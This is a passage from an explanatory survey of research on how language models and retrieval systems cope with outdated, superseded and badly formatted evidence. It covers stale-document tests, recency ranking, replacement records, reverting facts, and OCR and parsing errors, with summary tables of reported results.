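| Medicine | 36.0 | 76.0 | 30.2 | 66.0 |
| Law | 43.6 | 61.8 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| Software | 29.2 | 35.4 | 15.8 | 28.9 |
| Platform policy | 40.5 | 54.1 | 14.6 | 41.7 |

A separate experiment on the medical questions varied the heading and the instruction independently. With the plain heading, the instruction to follow the document raised the rate from 37 to 75 percent for Qwen and from 30 to 66 percent for Llama. (Qwen's neutral figure differs from the one in the table because the set of questions differed slightly.) For each model, 19 more answers became wrong and none became right. The false "most current" label mattered only without that instruction, and then mainly for Qwen, whose rate rose from 37 to 61 percent.

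#### Obedience or misjudgement

As in the studies by Fasolino and by Han and colleagues, a model told to follow the document may have just obeyed. The 66 and 75 percent figures are therefore weak evidence of whether the models could tell old advice from current advice. The same is true of the study's widest range, 17 to 91 percent across four open models and the four subjects, because those prompts also told the model to follow the document. Developers often write such instructions, so the figures are still useful to them as a measure of what the instruction does.

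This objection does not undermine the neutral figures, which are 30 and 37 percent in medicine and 15 to 44 percent in the other subjects. However, they come only from the two small models. The extra text alone may also cause some of these losses, and a control with an unrelated document would show whether it does.

Ahmed and colleagues contrast these losses with the models' use of current documents, which they put at 97 to 100 percent. They measured this on medical questions that six open models had answered wrongly from memory, and the prompt again instructed the models to follow the document. The result shows that the models could use a document to correct themselves, but not that they would follow a current document more readily than an old one if left to decide, which a test of discernment would need to measure.

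GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the 87 medical questions correctly from memory, but an old document changed 74 of those answers. The appendix that reports this result doesn't name the prompt. GPT-5.5 was probably told to follow the document, because the paper describes that instruction as its standard wording for these tests and presents the result alongside others obtained with it. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often a recent model is misled under a neutral prompt. Far fewer of GPT-5.5's correct answers changed in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15).

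### One document, two dates

The study's second experiment addresses the problem more directly, using 50 reversals for which official sources showed exactly when the old advice stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues gave each model the same old document twice, once with a date when the advice was still valid and once with a date when it no longer was. The question, the two answer options and the instructions stayed the same. The model had to judge whether the document applied and choose an answer.

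The applicability gap compares the two dates:

G = R(valid) − R(stale)

R is the share of cases in which the model chose the old answer, and G is R while the advice is valid minus R once it is outdated. If the model chooses the old answer in 40 of 50 cases while the advice is valid and in 34 of 50 once it is outdated, G is 0.80 − 0.68 = 0.12. A model that always follows the document gets zero, and so does one that always gives today's answer. Only a model that changes its answer with the date can get 1.

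The researchers tried this with the dates alone and then with an explicit statement of when the advice stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table. The neutral instructions gave these gaps:

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
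| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Qwen-72B switched from the old answer to the current one on 6 of the 50 reversals when given dates alone, and on all 50 when given an explicit end date.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models can use validity information but don't reliably infer it from dates. The evidence supports the first claim well for the two large models. The second claim is harder to judge because the dates alone don't contain the answer. A model that sees advice from 2015 and a question about 2024 must already know that the advice changed, and roughly when. The researchers chose these reversals for their clear end dates, not because the models knew about the changes, so some of the small gaps may reflect missing knowledge. The explicit version removes that difficulty but reduces the task to comparing two dates, so a perfect score there doesn't show that a model would notice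 an outdated page by itself.

#### Swapping the date inside the model

Ahmed and colleagues also examined how the date affects the answer inside the two large models. A language model represents each piece of its prompt as a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Using two prompts that differed only in the date of the question, they copied the numbers for the date from the "still valid" prompt into the "stale" prompt and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the old answer.

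It moved by 23.08 points on the model's internal scoring scale for Qwen-72B and by 7.82 points for Llama-70B. The opposite swap moved it in the other direction. Copying the numbers at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect.

The researchers made the main swap at the model's first layer, where replacing the model's internal numbers for a date is nearly the same as retyping the date. Retyping it changed the preference by 23.07 and 7.78 points, so the swap's matching effect mostly confirms that the method works rather than showing something new.

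The later, more informative measurements track when the date's influence reaches the position where the model produces its answer. About three quarters of that influence had arrived by layer 39 in Llama-70B, and about four fifths by layer 63 in Qwen-72B. The components that carried it also helped the models compare ordinary dates and check whether a number exceeded a threshold. The models therefore seem to handle an explicit end date with a general comparison mechanism rather than one specific to outdated evidence. This analysis used at most 20 reversals per model, all chosen because the model already switched its answer correctly.

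#### When the replacement is also in view

Newer models can do much better when they see both the old document and its replacement. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested models as reviewers of answers they had not written. It used the Internet Engineering Task Force's numbered standards, known as RFCs, because the publisher records which RFC replaced which. From 48 replacements, it built questions of the form "As of this date, which document specifies this protocol?" The answer cited the old RFC, which was right if the date fell before the replacement and wrong if it fell after.

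The reviewer saw the titles, dates and summaries of both RFCs, but no sentence that mentioned the replacement. GPT-5.5 identified the old RFC as replaced in 46 of the 48 later versions and in none of the earlier ones, a gap of 0.96 when calculated as above. The gap was 0.90 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.65 for the open model Gemma 4 26B.

These gaps aren't directly comparable with those of Ahmed and colleagues, since reviewing a citation is a different task and the newer RFC was available to read. But they do show that recent models don't simply flag anything old. A model in an earlier pilot flagged almost every old citation whatever its date, and it would have scored highly on a test without the earlier versions.

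The models had more trouble with updates, where a newer RFC amends part of an older one without replacing it. Each of the four models wrongly called the older document replaced in 6 to 9 of 48 such cases, always when the two titles were nearly identical. Shah and colleagues suspect that the models treat a close resemblance between two documents as a sign that one replaces the other. That often works for RFCs, but it would fail for a price list and its supplement. A few of the errors are debatable, because some updates introduce a new version of the protocol that a reader might reasonably prefer.

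### The newest-document shortcut

In practice, the search usually returns old and new passages together. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation with 96,124 questions built from monthly copies of Wikipedia. Software found sentences that had changed between two copies, and a small language model filtered out changes that affected only the wording. A larger model then wrote a question for each factual change, with its current and outdated answers.

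Each prompt included today's date, the time of each passage's last edit, and an instruction to prioritize the most current information. A correct answer scored 1, an admission of not knowing scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −1. The table shows average scores, in percent, for prompts containing the current passage and six others. In the middle column, all six were distractors, and in the last column, one of the six was an outdated passage.

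| Model | Six distractors | Five distractors and one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.2 | 33.4 |

The number of distractors hardly affected Llama 70B, so its errors came from the outdated claim rather than the length of the prompt. The models gave more wrong answers when the search found only outdated passages than when it found nothing relevant, because they more often declined to answer when nothing relevant was found.

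The order of the passages also mattered. When the prompt contained only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 70B scored 83.9 with the current one first and 61.0 with it second. Qwen 7B did better with the current passage second, scoring 61.5 rather than 7.8. Such large effects of position make it very unlikely that the models were comparing the dates.

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, object to how such tests are built. They compared the document dates in HoH and in LongSeal, a similar benchmark, and found that nearly every misleading document was older than the right one. A program could therefore pass by always picking the newest document, without understanding any of them. The models in HoH did poorly even though their instructions pointed towards this shortcut, so their failures are still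 informative, but success on such a test would be hard to interpret.

The shortcut of trusting the newest page fails easily outside these tests. The newest page may answer a slightly different question, or a website may put a new date on an old article. For a question about the past, the newest page may describe the wrong period.

#### Where search systems go wrong

Hu and colleagues gathered 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three existing sets. With web search, GPT-5.4 answered 70.1 percent correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.6 percent. To find out why the models missed the other questions, the researchers first checked whether the search had returned the necessary evidence. They then asked each question again with only the right documents in the prompt. If the model succeeded, they added the other search results back. A model that failed this last test could answer from the right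 documents alone, but not when they were mixed with other pages.

Of the GPT-5.4 failures reviewed, 88.9 percent involved problems after the search and 27.8 percent involved problems with the search itself, with some involving both. For Gemini, the figures were 100 and 23.1 percent. Better searching alone would therefore not have fixed most of these errors. The review also found mistakes in the answer key, about three quarters of which were answers that had gone out of date.

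#### Four sets of misleading documents

The researchers then fixed the documents for each question and varied what accompanied the right ones. One example concerns who has won the most Grammy awards for Album of the Year. An old page reports a tie between two sound engineers with four wins each. A newer page correctly reports that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists, which is a narrower question. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4-mini:

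| Setting | Documents added to the right ones | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right documents only | None | 70.8 |
| Outdated only | Up to 20 older pages | 64.6 |
| Mixed | Up to 10 older pages and 10 pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6 |
| Mixed with altered pages, sources shown | Up to 10 pages from the mixed set, 5 old pages with new dates and 5 pages with invented answers | 43.1 |
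| Mixed with altered pages, sources hidden | The same pages without web addresses | 34.0 |

Outdated pages alone lowered the score by only 6.3 points. Real pages on neighbouring questions, which the researchers chose to be newer than the right page where possible, lowered it by another 9 points. This second drop is uncertain because there were 144 questions, and its 95 percent interval runs from 1.4 to 16.7 points. The prompts were broadly similar in length, and in separate checks neither the position of the right document nor the number of outdated ones made a clear difference.

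The mixed setting is the most relevant to ordinary defects because the last two settings contain deliberate falsehoods. However, a website can also put a new date on an old page by accident, for example when it moves to new software. The lowest score is the hardest to interpret because each invented page was a copy of a correct one with the answer changed. Once the addresses are removed, little may remain to tell the two apart. Two people checked 30 questions and could always find the right answer, but Hu and colleagues accept that some of the others may be undecidable.

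The researchers also swapped labels between correct and misleading documents without changing the text. Swapping dates in the outdated-only setting lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping web addresses in the setting with altered pages lowered it by 23.6 points. They conclude that models judge evidence more by surface signals than by content.

That reading is harsh, because the prompt told the models to order the documents by date and find the latest value that still held, so a model misled by false dates was following its instructions. The false pages also had addresses such as "totally-real-news.info", and a careful human reader would distrust a correct document with that label too. The swaps do show that a model's accuracy depends on whether the labels are true, and most remedies for outdated evidence rely on such labels.

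### Sorting by date

The simplest remedy is to make the search prefer newer documents. Ahmed and colleagues took the four documents most similar to a question and ranked them again by this score:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement wording

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The last term is 1 if the text explicitly mentions a replacement and 0 if it doesn't. The collection held one current and two outdated documents per question.

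When the dates were correct, the new ranking reduced wrong answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, but more than half of the answers were still wrong in every case. For GPT-4o on legal questions, the rate fell from 70 to 61 percent. These rates appear to cover all the questions, including those the model got wrong from memory. The formula may be part of the reason so many errors remained. In a collection that spans 25 years, a document that is three years newer gains only 0.06 points, so an older document that matches the question slightly better can still rank higher. The benefit nearly vanished without dates, and with wrong dates the ranking never chose the current document.

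A stronger preference for new documents can also push current ones out of the results. Ouyang and colleagues made their search engine penalize documents more the older they were. The share of questions with an outdated document among the top five results fell from 88 to 50 percent, but the share with a current one also fell, from 87 to 70 percent. Pages about other subjects can outrank the right page because someone edited them more recently.

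*When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) reports an extreme case of the same problem. When the memory sorted entries purely by date, the model almost never gave an outdated answer, but it attempted only 72 of 130 questions, apparently because recent but unrelated entries had pushed out the relevant ones.

Language models also favour newer dates when they rank search results. Fang, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added made-up publication dates to passages from a standard search test and asked seven models to rank them. The dates alone moved some passages by as many as 95 places. When the models compared two equally relevant passages, the dates reversed up to 25 percent of their choices on average. All seven models were affected, though larger ones less so. A model with this bias may rank an outdated leaflet that was recently re-uploaded above a correct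 older page.

### Stating how long a claim holds

A system can instead store the period for which each claim is valid. The results with explicit end dates suggest that a capable model would use this information well. But the information is hard to get, because authors seldom know when their statements will stop being true. The leaflet from January 2025, for example, was written before anyone had decided to raise the price.

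*post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a system that records a start or end date for a fact only if the text gives one. It discards vague expressions such as "later", on the grounds that a wrong date is worse than none. Dates are rare in most collections, and the system treats a fact without dates as valid at all times, so an undated stale claim is treated as current until something contradicts it. When two facts conflict, the system treats the one from the later document as current and marks the older one as superseded without deleting it.

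To correct outdated evidence, a retrieval system must connect it to the document that supersedes it, which may look quite different. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a security flaw in the software library lodash is still unpatched. The original warning matches the question almost word for word and states that no fix exists. The release note announcing the fix uses other words and ranks 420th among 2,300 documents, so a system that passes only the top five to the model would leave it out.

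Bacellar therefore adds a second step. After finding a relevant document, the system looks up others about the same security flaw, court case or drug and checks whether a later one replaces it. A question counts as a success only if the answer is right and the results include every document that voids another document in them. Ordinary search succeeded on 27.0 percent of questions about security flaws, 17.2 percent of those about overruled US Supreme Court decisions and 6.4 percent of those about drug records. The two-step search reached 97.5, 92.6 and 77.4 percent.

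In another test, GPT-4o-mini answered incorrectly that a flaw was unpatched on 39 percent of questions with ordinary search and 16 percent with the two-step version. These areas have formal rules about which document replaces which, and usually an identifier that links the documents, but few leaflets have either.

### Records of what replaced what

Where a publisher keeps a list of replacements, a system can show the model the relevant entry. Shah and colleagues tested this with the same reviewers and RFCs. With a correct entry, three of the four models caught all 48 outdated citations and Gemma caught 47. A lookup in the list would have caught all 48 without a language model. The correct entries also prevented most false alarms about updates.

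Real lists have gaps, so the researchers removed half of the 48 replacements. For these 24, the list now described the old RFC as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each model still caught:

| Reviewer | No list | List with gaps | Same list, labelled an unverified note | Same list, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
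| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every model did worse with the incomplete list than with no list, even though it still had both RFCs. The models usually accepted the citation without comment. Removing a second random set of entries gave the same pattern. Performance also dropped when the entry was true. With an entry that correctly read "no replacement recorded", the models caught 6, 10, 11 and 0 of the 24.

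After a warning that the list was incomplete, the three commercial models recovered most of the detections they had lost, but they also raised false alarms again. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of the 48 updates when it relied on the list, but flagged 8 after the warning, the same number as with no list. The list was right about all of these updates. The warning seems to have led the models to disregard the list, when weighing it against the texts would have been better.

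### Facts that change back

Always treating the latest entry in a list as current also depends on facts never returning to an earlier value. If the stamp price rises from 80 to 90 cents and the system then reads "80 cents" again, the regulator may have reversed the increase, or somebody may have uploaded the old leaflet again.

Yadav shows that no rule can distinguish a real reversal from a re-reading of the old value if it sees only the values and the order in which they arrived. If the old value is A and the new one is B, the system observes A, B, A in both cases. The right answer is A after a real reversal and B after a re-reading. A fixed rule gives the same output for the same input, so it must be wrong in at least one case. A more powerful model wouldn't help, because the input doesn't contain the information needed to tell the cases apart.

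Yadav measured the effect on 130 changes taken from software fixes, such as a setting that moved from one value to another. The memory under test came from *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), an earlier paper by Yadav. It gives each fact a start date, an end date and a link to whatever replaced it, and it shows the model only facts that are currently valid. The table gives percentages:

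| Condition | Correct | Gave the old value |
|---|---|---|
| Each value changes once | 98.5 | 0.0 |
| The old statement then appears again | 10.8 | 88.5 |
| Same, but retired values cannot return | 97.7 | 0.8 |

The rule in the last row repairs the damage only because every old value that returned in this test was a re-reading. If a value had really changed back, the same rule would keep the wrong one. Yadav's solution is to restore an old value only when a trusted source reports an actual change, such as an official notice from the regulator. The text of an ordinary retrieved page shouldn't count as such a report, since an obsolete page can also be presented as current.

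The exact percentages matter less than the argument. Yadav sells the memory system, chose changes that suited it, added the last rule after seeing the failure, and tested that rule on the same 130 cases. A small model wrote the answers, and a smaller one from the same family graded them. The test also doesn't show how often re-readings occur in real use.

Showing the model a value's history can also cause errors. The small model answered 95.4 percent of Yadav's questions correctly when the prompt gave only the current value, but 84.6 percent when the prompt also gave the old one ("was A; it is now B"). In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a study of memory for AI agents, a memory that displayed replaced entries as separate records led to 72 correct answers out of 81, compared with 79 for one that kept the history in ordinary prose.

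These results favour hiding old values when the question is about the present. But a customer who asks in May what a stamp cost in February needs the old 80-cent entry. The system therefore has to work out which date a question is about before it decides what to show the model. Yadav's memory system keeps retired facts for questions about the past, but the paper that introduced it reports no tests on such questions.

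## Badly formatted evidence

A model should usually rely on a badly formatted document, unlike a false or stale claim. Suppose a scan of the postal service's current price list reaches the model as "Stand ard lettcr | | 90 c". The text is garbled but still gives the right price, so the model should answer 90 cents. Rejecting the list would be a case of missed evidence, and a model that distrusted all garbled text would make that mistake often.

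### Damaged form and changed meaning

Formatting damage can change what a text means. If a drug page gives a dose as 5.0 mg and the scanning software misses the decimal point, the model receives "50 mg". This is ten times the right dose, and the text shows no sign of damage.

A tester who has the original page can separate the two cases by asking a careful reader who has not seen the original to answer the question from the damaged page alone. The tester then compares this answer with the one the original supports.

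| Damaged text | Reader's answer | What the damage did | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "d0se: 5.0 m g" | 5 mg | Changed only the form | Use the page |
| "dose: 50 mg" | 50 mg | Changed the meaning | Do not rely on the page |
| "dose: 5#0 mg" | Cannot tell | Destroyed the information | Look elsewhere or abstain |

The effect of scrambling text depends on the question. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) scrambled the letters inside words to see whether models could still answer questions. In one passage about an opinion survey, their program also scrambled the digits of a year, changing 2010 to 2100. The question asked for a percentage, which was intact, but if it had asked when the survey took place, the passage would have given the wrong year.

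Some testers now check automatically that an edit preserves meaning. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses one language model to check that the altered text still implies the original and another to check that the answer is unchanged. *perturber* (2026), a tool with 68 kinds of edit, measures how well each kind preserves meaning. These measurements exposed two faults in the tool.

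Automated checks for transcription errors can miss a change of one character. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang et al., 2026) grades these errors by their consequences. Writing 1,250 as 1,350 is a critical error that must lower the score by at least ten points out of 100, while writing it as 1250 must not lower it at all. An early version of the scoring program treated a change from 35 to 3.5 as rewording. It deducted the required ten points in only 56 percent of 45 test tables, and in 98 percent after a correction.

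Detecting the 50 mg error is harder for the answering model than for the tester because the model doesn't have the original. It can detect the error only from its training, another passage, or a clue on the same page, such as an instruction to take two 2.5 mg tablets. ClashEval's altered doses pose the same problem for the model.

### Where the damage comes from

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of a page into text, and it can make serious errors even on clean pages. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) shows one such error that changed a pressure value by six orders of magnitude and another that added a digit to a software timeout, making it ten times as long.

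OCR can also copy every character correctly but lose a mark that changes the meaning. In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026) describe a contract that set a 60-day deadline after someone had struck out "ninety (90)". Without the strikethrough, the text read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The answering model attributed the wording to "drafting errors" and could not identify the deadline. Sun and colleagues count this as a failure, but the reader test suggests judging it less harshly, because the damaged text no longer shows which deadline applies and the model did not pick the wrong one.

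Tables lose their meaning when software flattens them into a line of text, because a number's position links it to a row and a column. A table that continues onto a second page has a similar problem if the column headings appear only on the first.

Retrieved web pages contain menus, tags and scripts that are irrelevant to the question. Stripping out all the markup also removes headings and table structure, so Tan, Dou and colleagues (2024) argue in *HtmlRAG* that systems should give models HTML instead of plain text.

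Finally, a bad cut between passages can drop a condition without leaving any sign, as when the leaflet's prices lost their "valid until" date. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* by deleting about a quarter of the characters from parts of the work records that AI agents learn from. They left the deletions unmarked because a visible gap would have shown the agent where to be careful.

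### OHRBench

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of how this damage moves through a retrieval system. Its test, OHRBench, contains 1,261 PDF documents with 8,561 pages, including textbooks, laws, newspapers and manuals. Annotators corrected a machine transcription of the pages, which then served as the error-free text. GPT-4o wrote questions about plain text, tables, formulas, charts, and paragraphs split by the page layout. The researchers dropped questions that models could answer from memory, which left 8,498.

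They distinguish two kinds of noise. Semantic noise consists of recognition errors that affect the text's meaning. To produce it, they distorted the page images, for example with watermarks, and ran three OCR systems on them. Formatting noise consists of stray commands for bold type, italics or spacing, and different ways of writing the same table or formula. They used fixed rules to add it to the error-free text. They made mild, moderate and severe versions of both kinds.

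To compare the two kinds at similar strengths, the researchers measured the share of questions whose evidence had changed:

r = (number of questions with similarity ≤ 0.95) / (number of questions)

Similarity here is the proportion of the evidence that survives, in the right order, in the damaged text. This is a sensible measure of general damage, but it would miss a lost decimal point. If a 40-character sentence loses only its decimal point, 97.5 percent of it survives, and the question counts as unaffected.

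Zhang and colleagues tested the search step alone, then the answering step with the right page supplied, then the whole pipeline:

| Stage | Semantic noise | Formatting noise |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Performance fell by nearly half at the severe level for most systems | Little effect on plain text; losses of up to 12.7% on tables, formulas and charts |
| Answering from the right page | Performance fell by nearly half at the severe level for most models | Little effect on plain text; losses of up to 9.1% on tables, formulas and charts |
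| Whole pipeline | Every combination did worse | Little change with small models; a drop with the large one, mainly on tables, formulas and charts |

The bottom right cell looks odd because the large model, Qwen2-72B, coped better with formatting noise when it had the right page. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the large model's greater dependence on the search. A model that makes good use of the right passage loses more when stray markup stops the search from finding it, and the small models, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, had made less use of the passage. A stronger model therefore cannot by itself fix badly formatted evidence, since some of the harm happens during the search, before the model reads anything.

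#### HTML, Markdown and LaTeX tables

The researchers also stored the same tables in three formats. HTML marks every cell with tags, Markdown separates cells with vertical bars, and LaTeX uses typesetting commands. The search did worst with HTML tables and about equally well with the other two. When models answered from the right page, HTML and LaTeX did about equally well, and Markdown did worse because it cannot represent a cell that spans several columns. HTML did worse over the whole pipeline because of its weaker search results. The best combination was Qwen2-72B with Markdown tables and vector search.

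Zhang and colleagues treat the choice of format as formatting noise, which they define as leaving the meaning unchanged. But losing merged cells may change the meaning. If a price list has the heading "Abroad" above two columns and the Markdown version puts it above only the first, a reader could think the second column lists domestic prices, so by the reader test the conversion changed the meaning.

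#### Real OCR systems

With the perfect text, the whole pipeline scored 36.1 out of 100, averaged over two search methods and two small models. With text from the best of the six OCR systems, it scored 31.1, which is 14 percent lower. The number of wrong characters did not reliably predict how much scores fell. MinerU's transcriptions were closer to the originals than Marker's, yet the search scored 50.1 with MinerU and 56.6 with Marker.

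### Parsing errors with current models

Current systems transcribe most of a page correctly. The table shows three of the 44 set-ups that Doulcet and colleagues tested in November 2026 on 4,317 pages. The overall score also covers formatting and the location of items on the page.

| System | Text | Tables | Charts | Forms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) | 90.3 | 94.6 | 92.6 | 81.8 | 90.1 |
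| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 74.1 | 77.8 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (low) | 89.7 | 92.8 | 68.2 | 77.2 | 84.2 |

The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaParse, and they chose how heavily to penalize each error, so the ranking deserves some caution. Grading errors by their consequences is still useful. On one page, a Mistral system added a table of percentages that was not in the document. That transcription scored 98.6 on an older measure, the same as an accurate one, but Doulcet and colleagues gave it 58.7 and the accurate one 100. They have not yet tested how well their scores predict wrong answers later in the pipeline.

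Sun and colleagues did measure answers. They collected 570 difficult documents from business use, ran ten OCR systems on them, and had GPT-5 answer questions from the retrieved text. With perfect text, GPT-5 answered 89.8 percent correctly on average, and with text from PaddleOCR-VL, the best of the ten, 73.5 percent. (Elsewhere the paper puts accuracy with perfect text at 100 percent for every type of document, which cannot also be right.) Averages over the OCR systems varied widely by type:

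| Type of document | OCR accuracy (%) | Answer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual fonts | 97.2 | 97.5 |
| Meaningful colours, underlining and similar marks | 82.9 | 52.8 |
| Watermarks | 80.5 | 90.2 |
| Historical books | 42.8 | 50.2 |
| Tables across pages | 40.7 | 63.8 |
| Very wide pages | 28.1 | 49.1 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that broken structure is harder for models to repair than damaged characters. This is plausible because a model can infer the few letters hidden by a watermark from the rest of the sentence, while a scrambled reading order leaves no intact sentence to use. But the OCR systems also made far fewer errors on the watermarked pages, so the results in the table could reflect the amount of damage as well as the kind.

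The second row stands out because the text is mostly right but the answers are often wrong. Part of this gap arises because people wrote the questions for these documents by hand to refer to marks such as underlining or red notes, and nobody can answer such a question from text that has lost the marks. The result shows that losing formatting can destroy information, but not how often ordinary questions depend on formatting. Giving GPT-5 the page images raised its accuracy on these documents from 40.3 to 51.6 percent but lowered its average over all types from 73.5 to 52.9 percent.

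### Changes of format that damage nothing

Format can also affect models when nothing is broken. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models with 4 billion to over 120 billion parameters. They changed punctuation and white space, switched between data formats such as JSON and YAML, and changed the language or position of the instructions. Even minor changes lowered performance. Romanou and colleagues, cited in *perturber*, found losses of up to 12 percent from changes that keep the meaning.

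Larger models seem less sensitive to prompt format. *When Punctuation Matters* compared ways of reducing this sensitivity in small open models and then tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. The accuracy of these two varied less, but on some tasks it still differed by 8 to 10 points between formats.

How a test collects answers also affects how sensitive models appear to be to format. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) made seven models answer with a single token and found that changes to the prompt affected their accuracy. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. Some apparent sensitivity to format may therefore be difficulty answering in the required form. All this work changed prompts or other inputs, not specifically retrieved documents, so it is only indirect evidence about how models handle those documents.

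### Recovering meaning from damaged text

Garg and Beck studied how models answer questions from damaged input. They tested five open models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3-32B, on questions about school science, common sense, and facts stated in a short passage. They damaged between 10 and 100 percent of the chosen text in four ways. Deleting words or replacing them with fillers such as "the" and "of" did the most harm. Scrambling letters did less, and inserting irrelevant sentences did the least. Accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased, most of all on the questions about passages.

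The clearest repair rates come from a small model that they trained from scratch to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. It had seen only undamaged sequences, and it got 99.9 percent of those right. When zeros replaced some of the numbers, it still often found the right continuation:

| Numbers replaced with zeros | Correct continuations (%) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9 |
| 30% | 67.0 |
| 50% | 22.6 |

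Recovery is possible here because the sequence is redundant, with every pair of intact neighbours showing the rule again. Prose is similarly redundant, so "hndas" is still readable as "hands". But if a page states a dose only once and one of its digits is corrupted, no reader can recover that digit unless the rest of the page implies it.

The experiments with language models avoided that case, because the program never damaged the words that gave the answer in a passage or the options in a multiple-choice question. They therefore show that models can find an intact answer in damaged surroundings, which is the common situation with stray markup, but not that models can restore a damaged answer. Some versions also left little of the question, and one about which skin surface produces the most heat became "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?" A correct answer to that may come more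 from the four options than from any recovered meaning.

Like Ahmed and colleagues, Garg and Beck swapped numbers inside the models, here from a run on undamaged text into a run on damaged text. In the early layers, replacing the numbers at the damaged words had the most effect. In later layers, replacing them at the intact words mattered most, and finally at the point where the model produces its answer.

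A simple classifier that read these internal numbers could tell damaged text from undamaged text almost perfectly, but predicting whether the model would fail was harder. Using only the first layer, the classifier predicted failure with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.80, and flagging the riskiest tenth of inputs caught 16 to 33 percent of the failures. The researchers did not test retrieval systems, and such a classifier would detect no damage in a cleanly printed "50 mg".

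Further training on damaged examples helped. After training on sequences with half the numbers replaced, the small model stayed at or above 50 percent accuracy until 90 percent of the numbers were gone, up from 40 percent before the training. It did almost as well as before on undamaged sequences. Llama 3 8B also generally improved, but how much depended on the task and the kind of damage.

### Nonsense that raised accuracy

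Some noise has appeared to help. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, built NoiserBench to compare seven kinds of noise, one of which was false assumptions in the question itself. They added the other six to prompts that contained a useful passage. Each question had four options: the right answer, two false ones and "Uncertain". The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven question sets:

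| Noise added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 86.5 |
| Strings of random words | 89.9 | 88.1 |
| Off-topic documents | 88.7 | 86.6 |
| Web addresses or code | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| Related documents without the answer | 85.4 | 83.7 |
| Spelling errors | 84.0 | 83.8 |
| False documents | 45.6 | 34.0 |

The random words, such as "history transform cover managed that hand black", accompanied the useful passage and left it intact, so the result doesn't mean that models read garbled evidence better. Spelling errors are the closest match here to evidence in damaged form, and they lowered both models' scores by about 2.6 points.

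Most of the headline gain also comes from one model. On one question set, random words raised the average accuracy of eight models from 72.2 to 79.7 percent, but Llama 2 13B, which went from 29.3 to 72.3 percent, accounts for more than 70 percent of the total gain. The other seven models each gained between 0.7 and 3.7 points, and their average rose from 78.3 to 80.8 percent.

Llama 2's starting score was hardly better than guessing among four options, and it fell to 12.3 percent when the prompt contained many spelling errors. Such a low score suggests that the model often chose "Uncertain" or gave answers that the scoring program could not match to an option. Random words may have led it to answer in the expected form, which would fix its output without improving its judgement of evidence.

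Wu and colleagues propose that the noise leads to clearer reasoning, more standard answer formats and greater confidence in the useful passage. To check the first two, they compared 100 pairs of answers from each of seven question sets by hand. On average, out of each 100 pairs, the reasoning was clearer with the noise in 37 and without it in 31, and the format was better with the noise in 26 and without it in 23. Over 700 pairs, chance would produce a format difference at least that large about a quarter of the time, and the reasoning difference is borderline statistically significant. The models were more confident with the noise, but that helps only if they are confident in the right passage.

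Alternatively, any extra text without a rival answer may have some effect, perhaps by changing the distance between the passages and the question. Off-topic documents gave Llama 3 about two thirds of the gain from random words, but gave Qwen2 almost none. Adding random words alongside a false passage raised accuracy by over 10 points on average, which would matter for discernment if the result held up. However, in the tests by Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells made some older models more likely to adopt a false claim. Adding irrelevant text on purpose is a poor remedy until someone can predict whether it will help or hurt a given model.

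### Does a polished page earn more trust?

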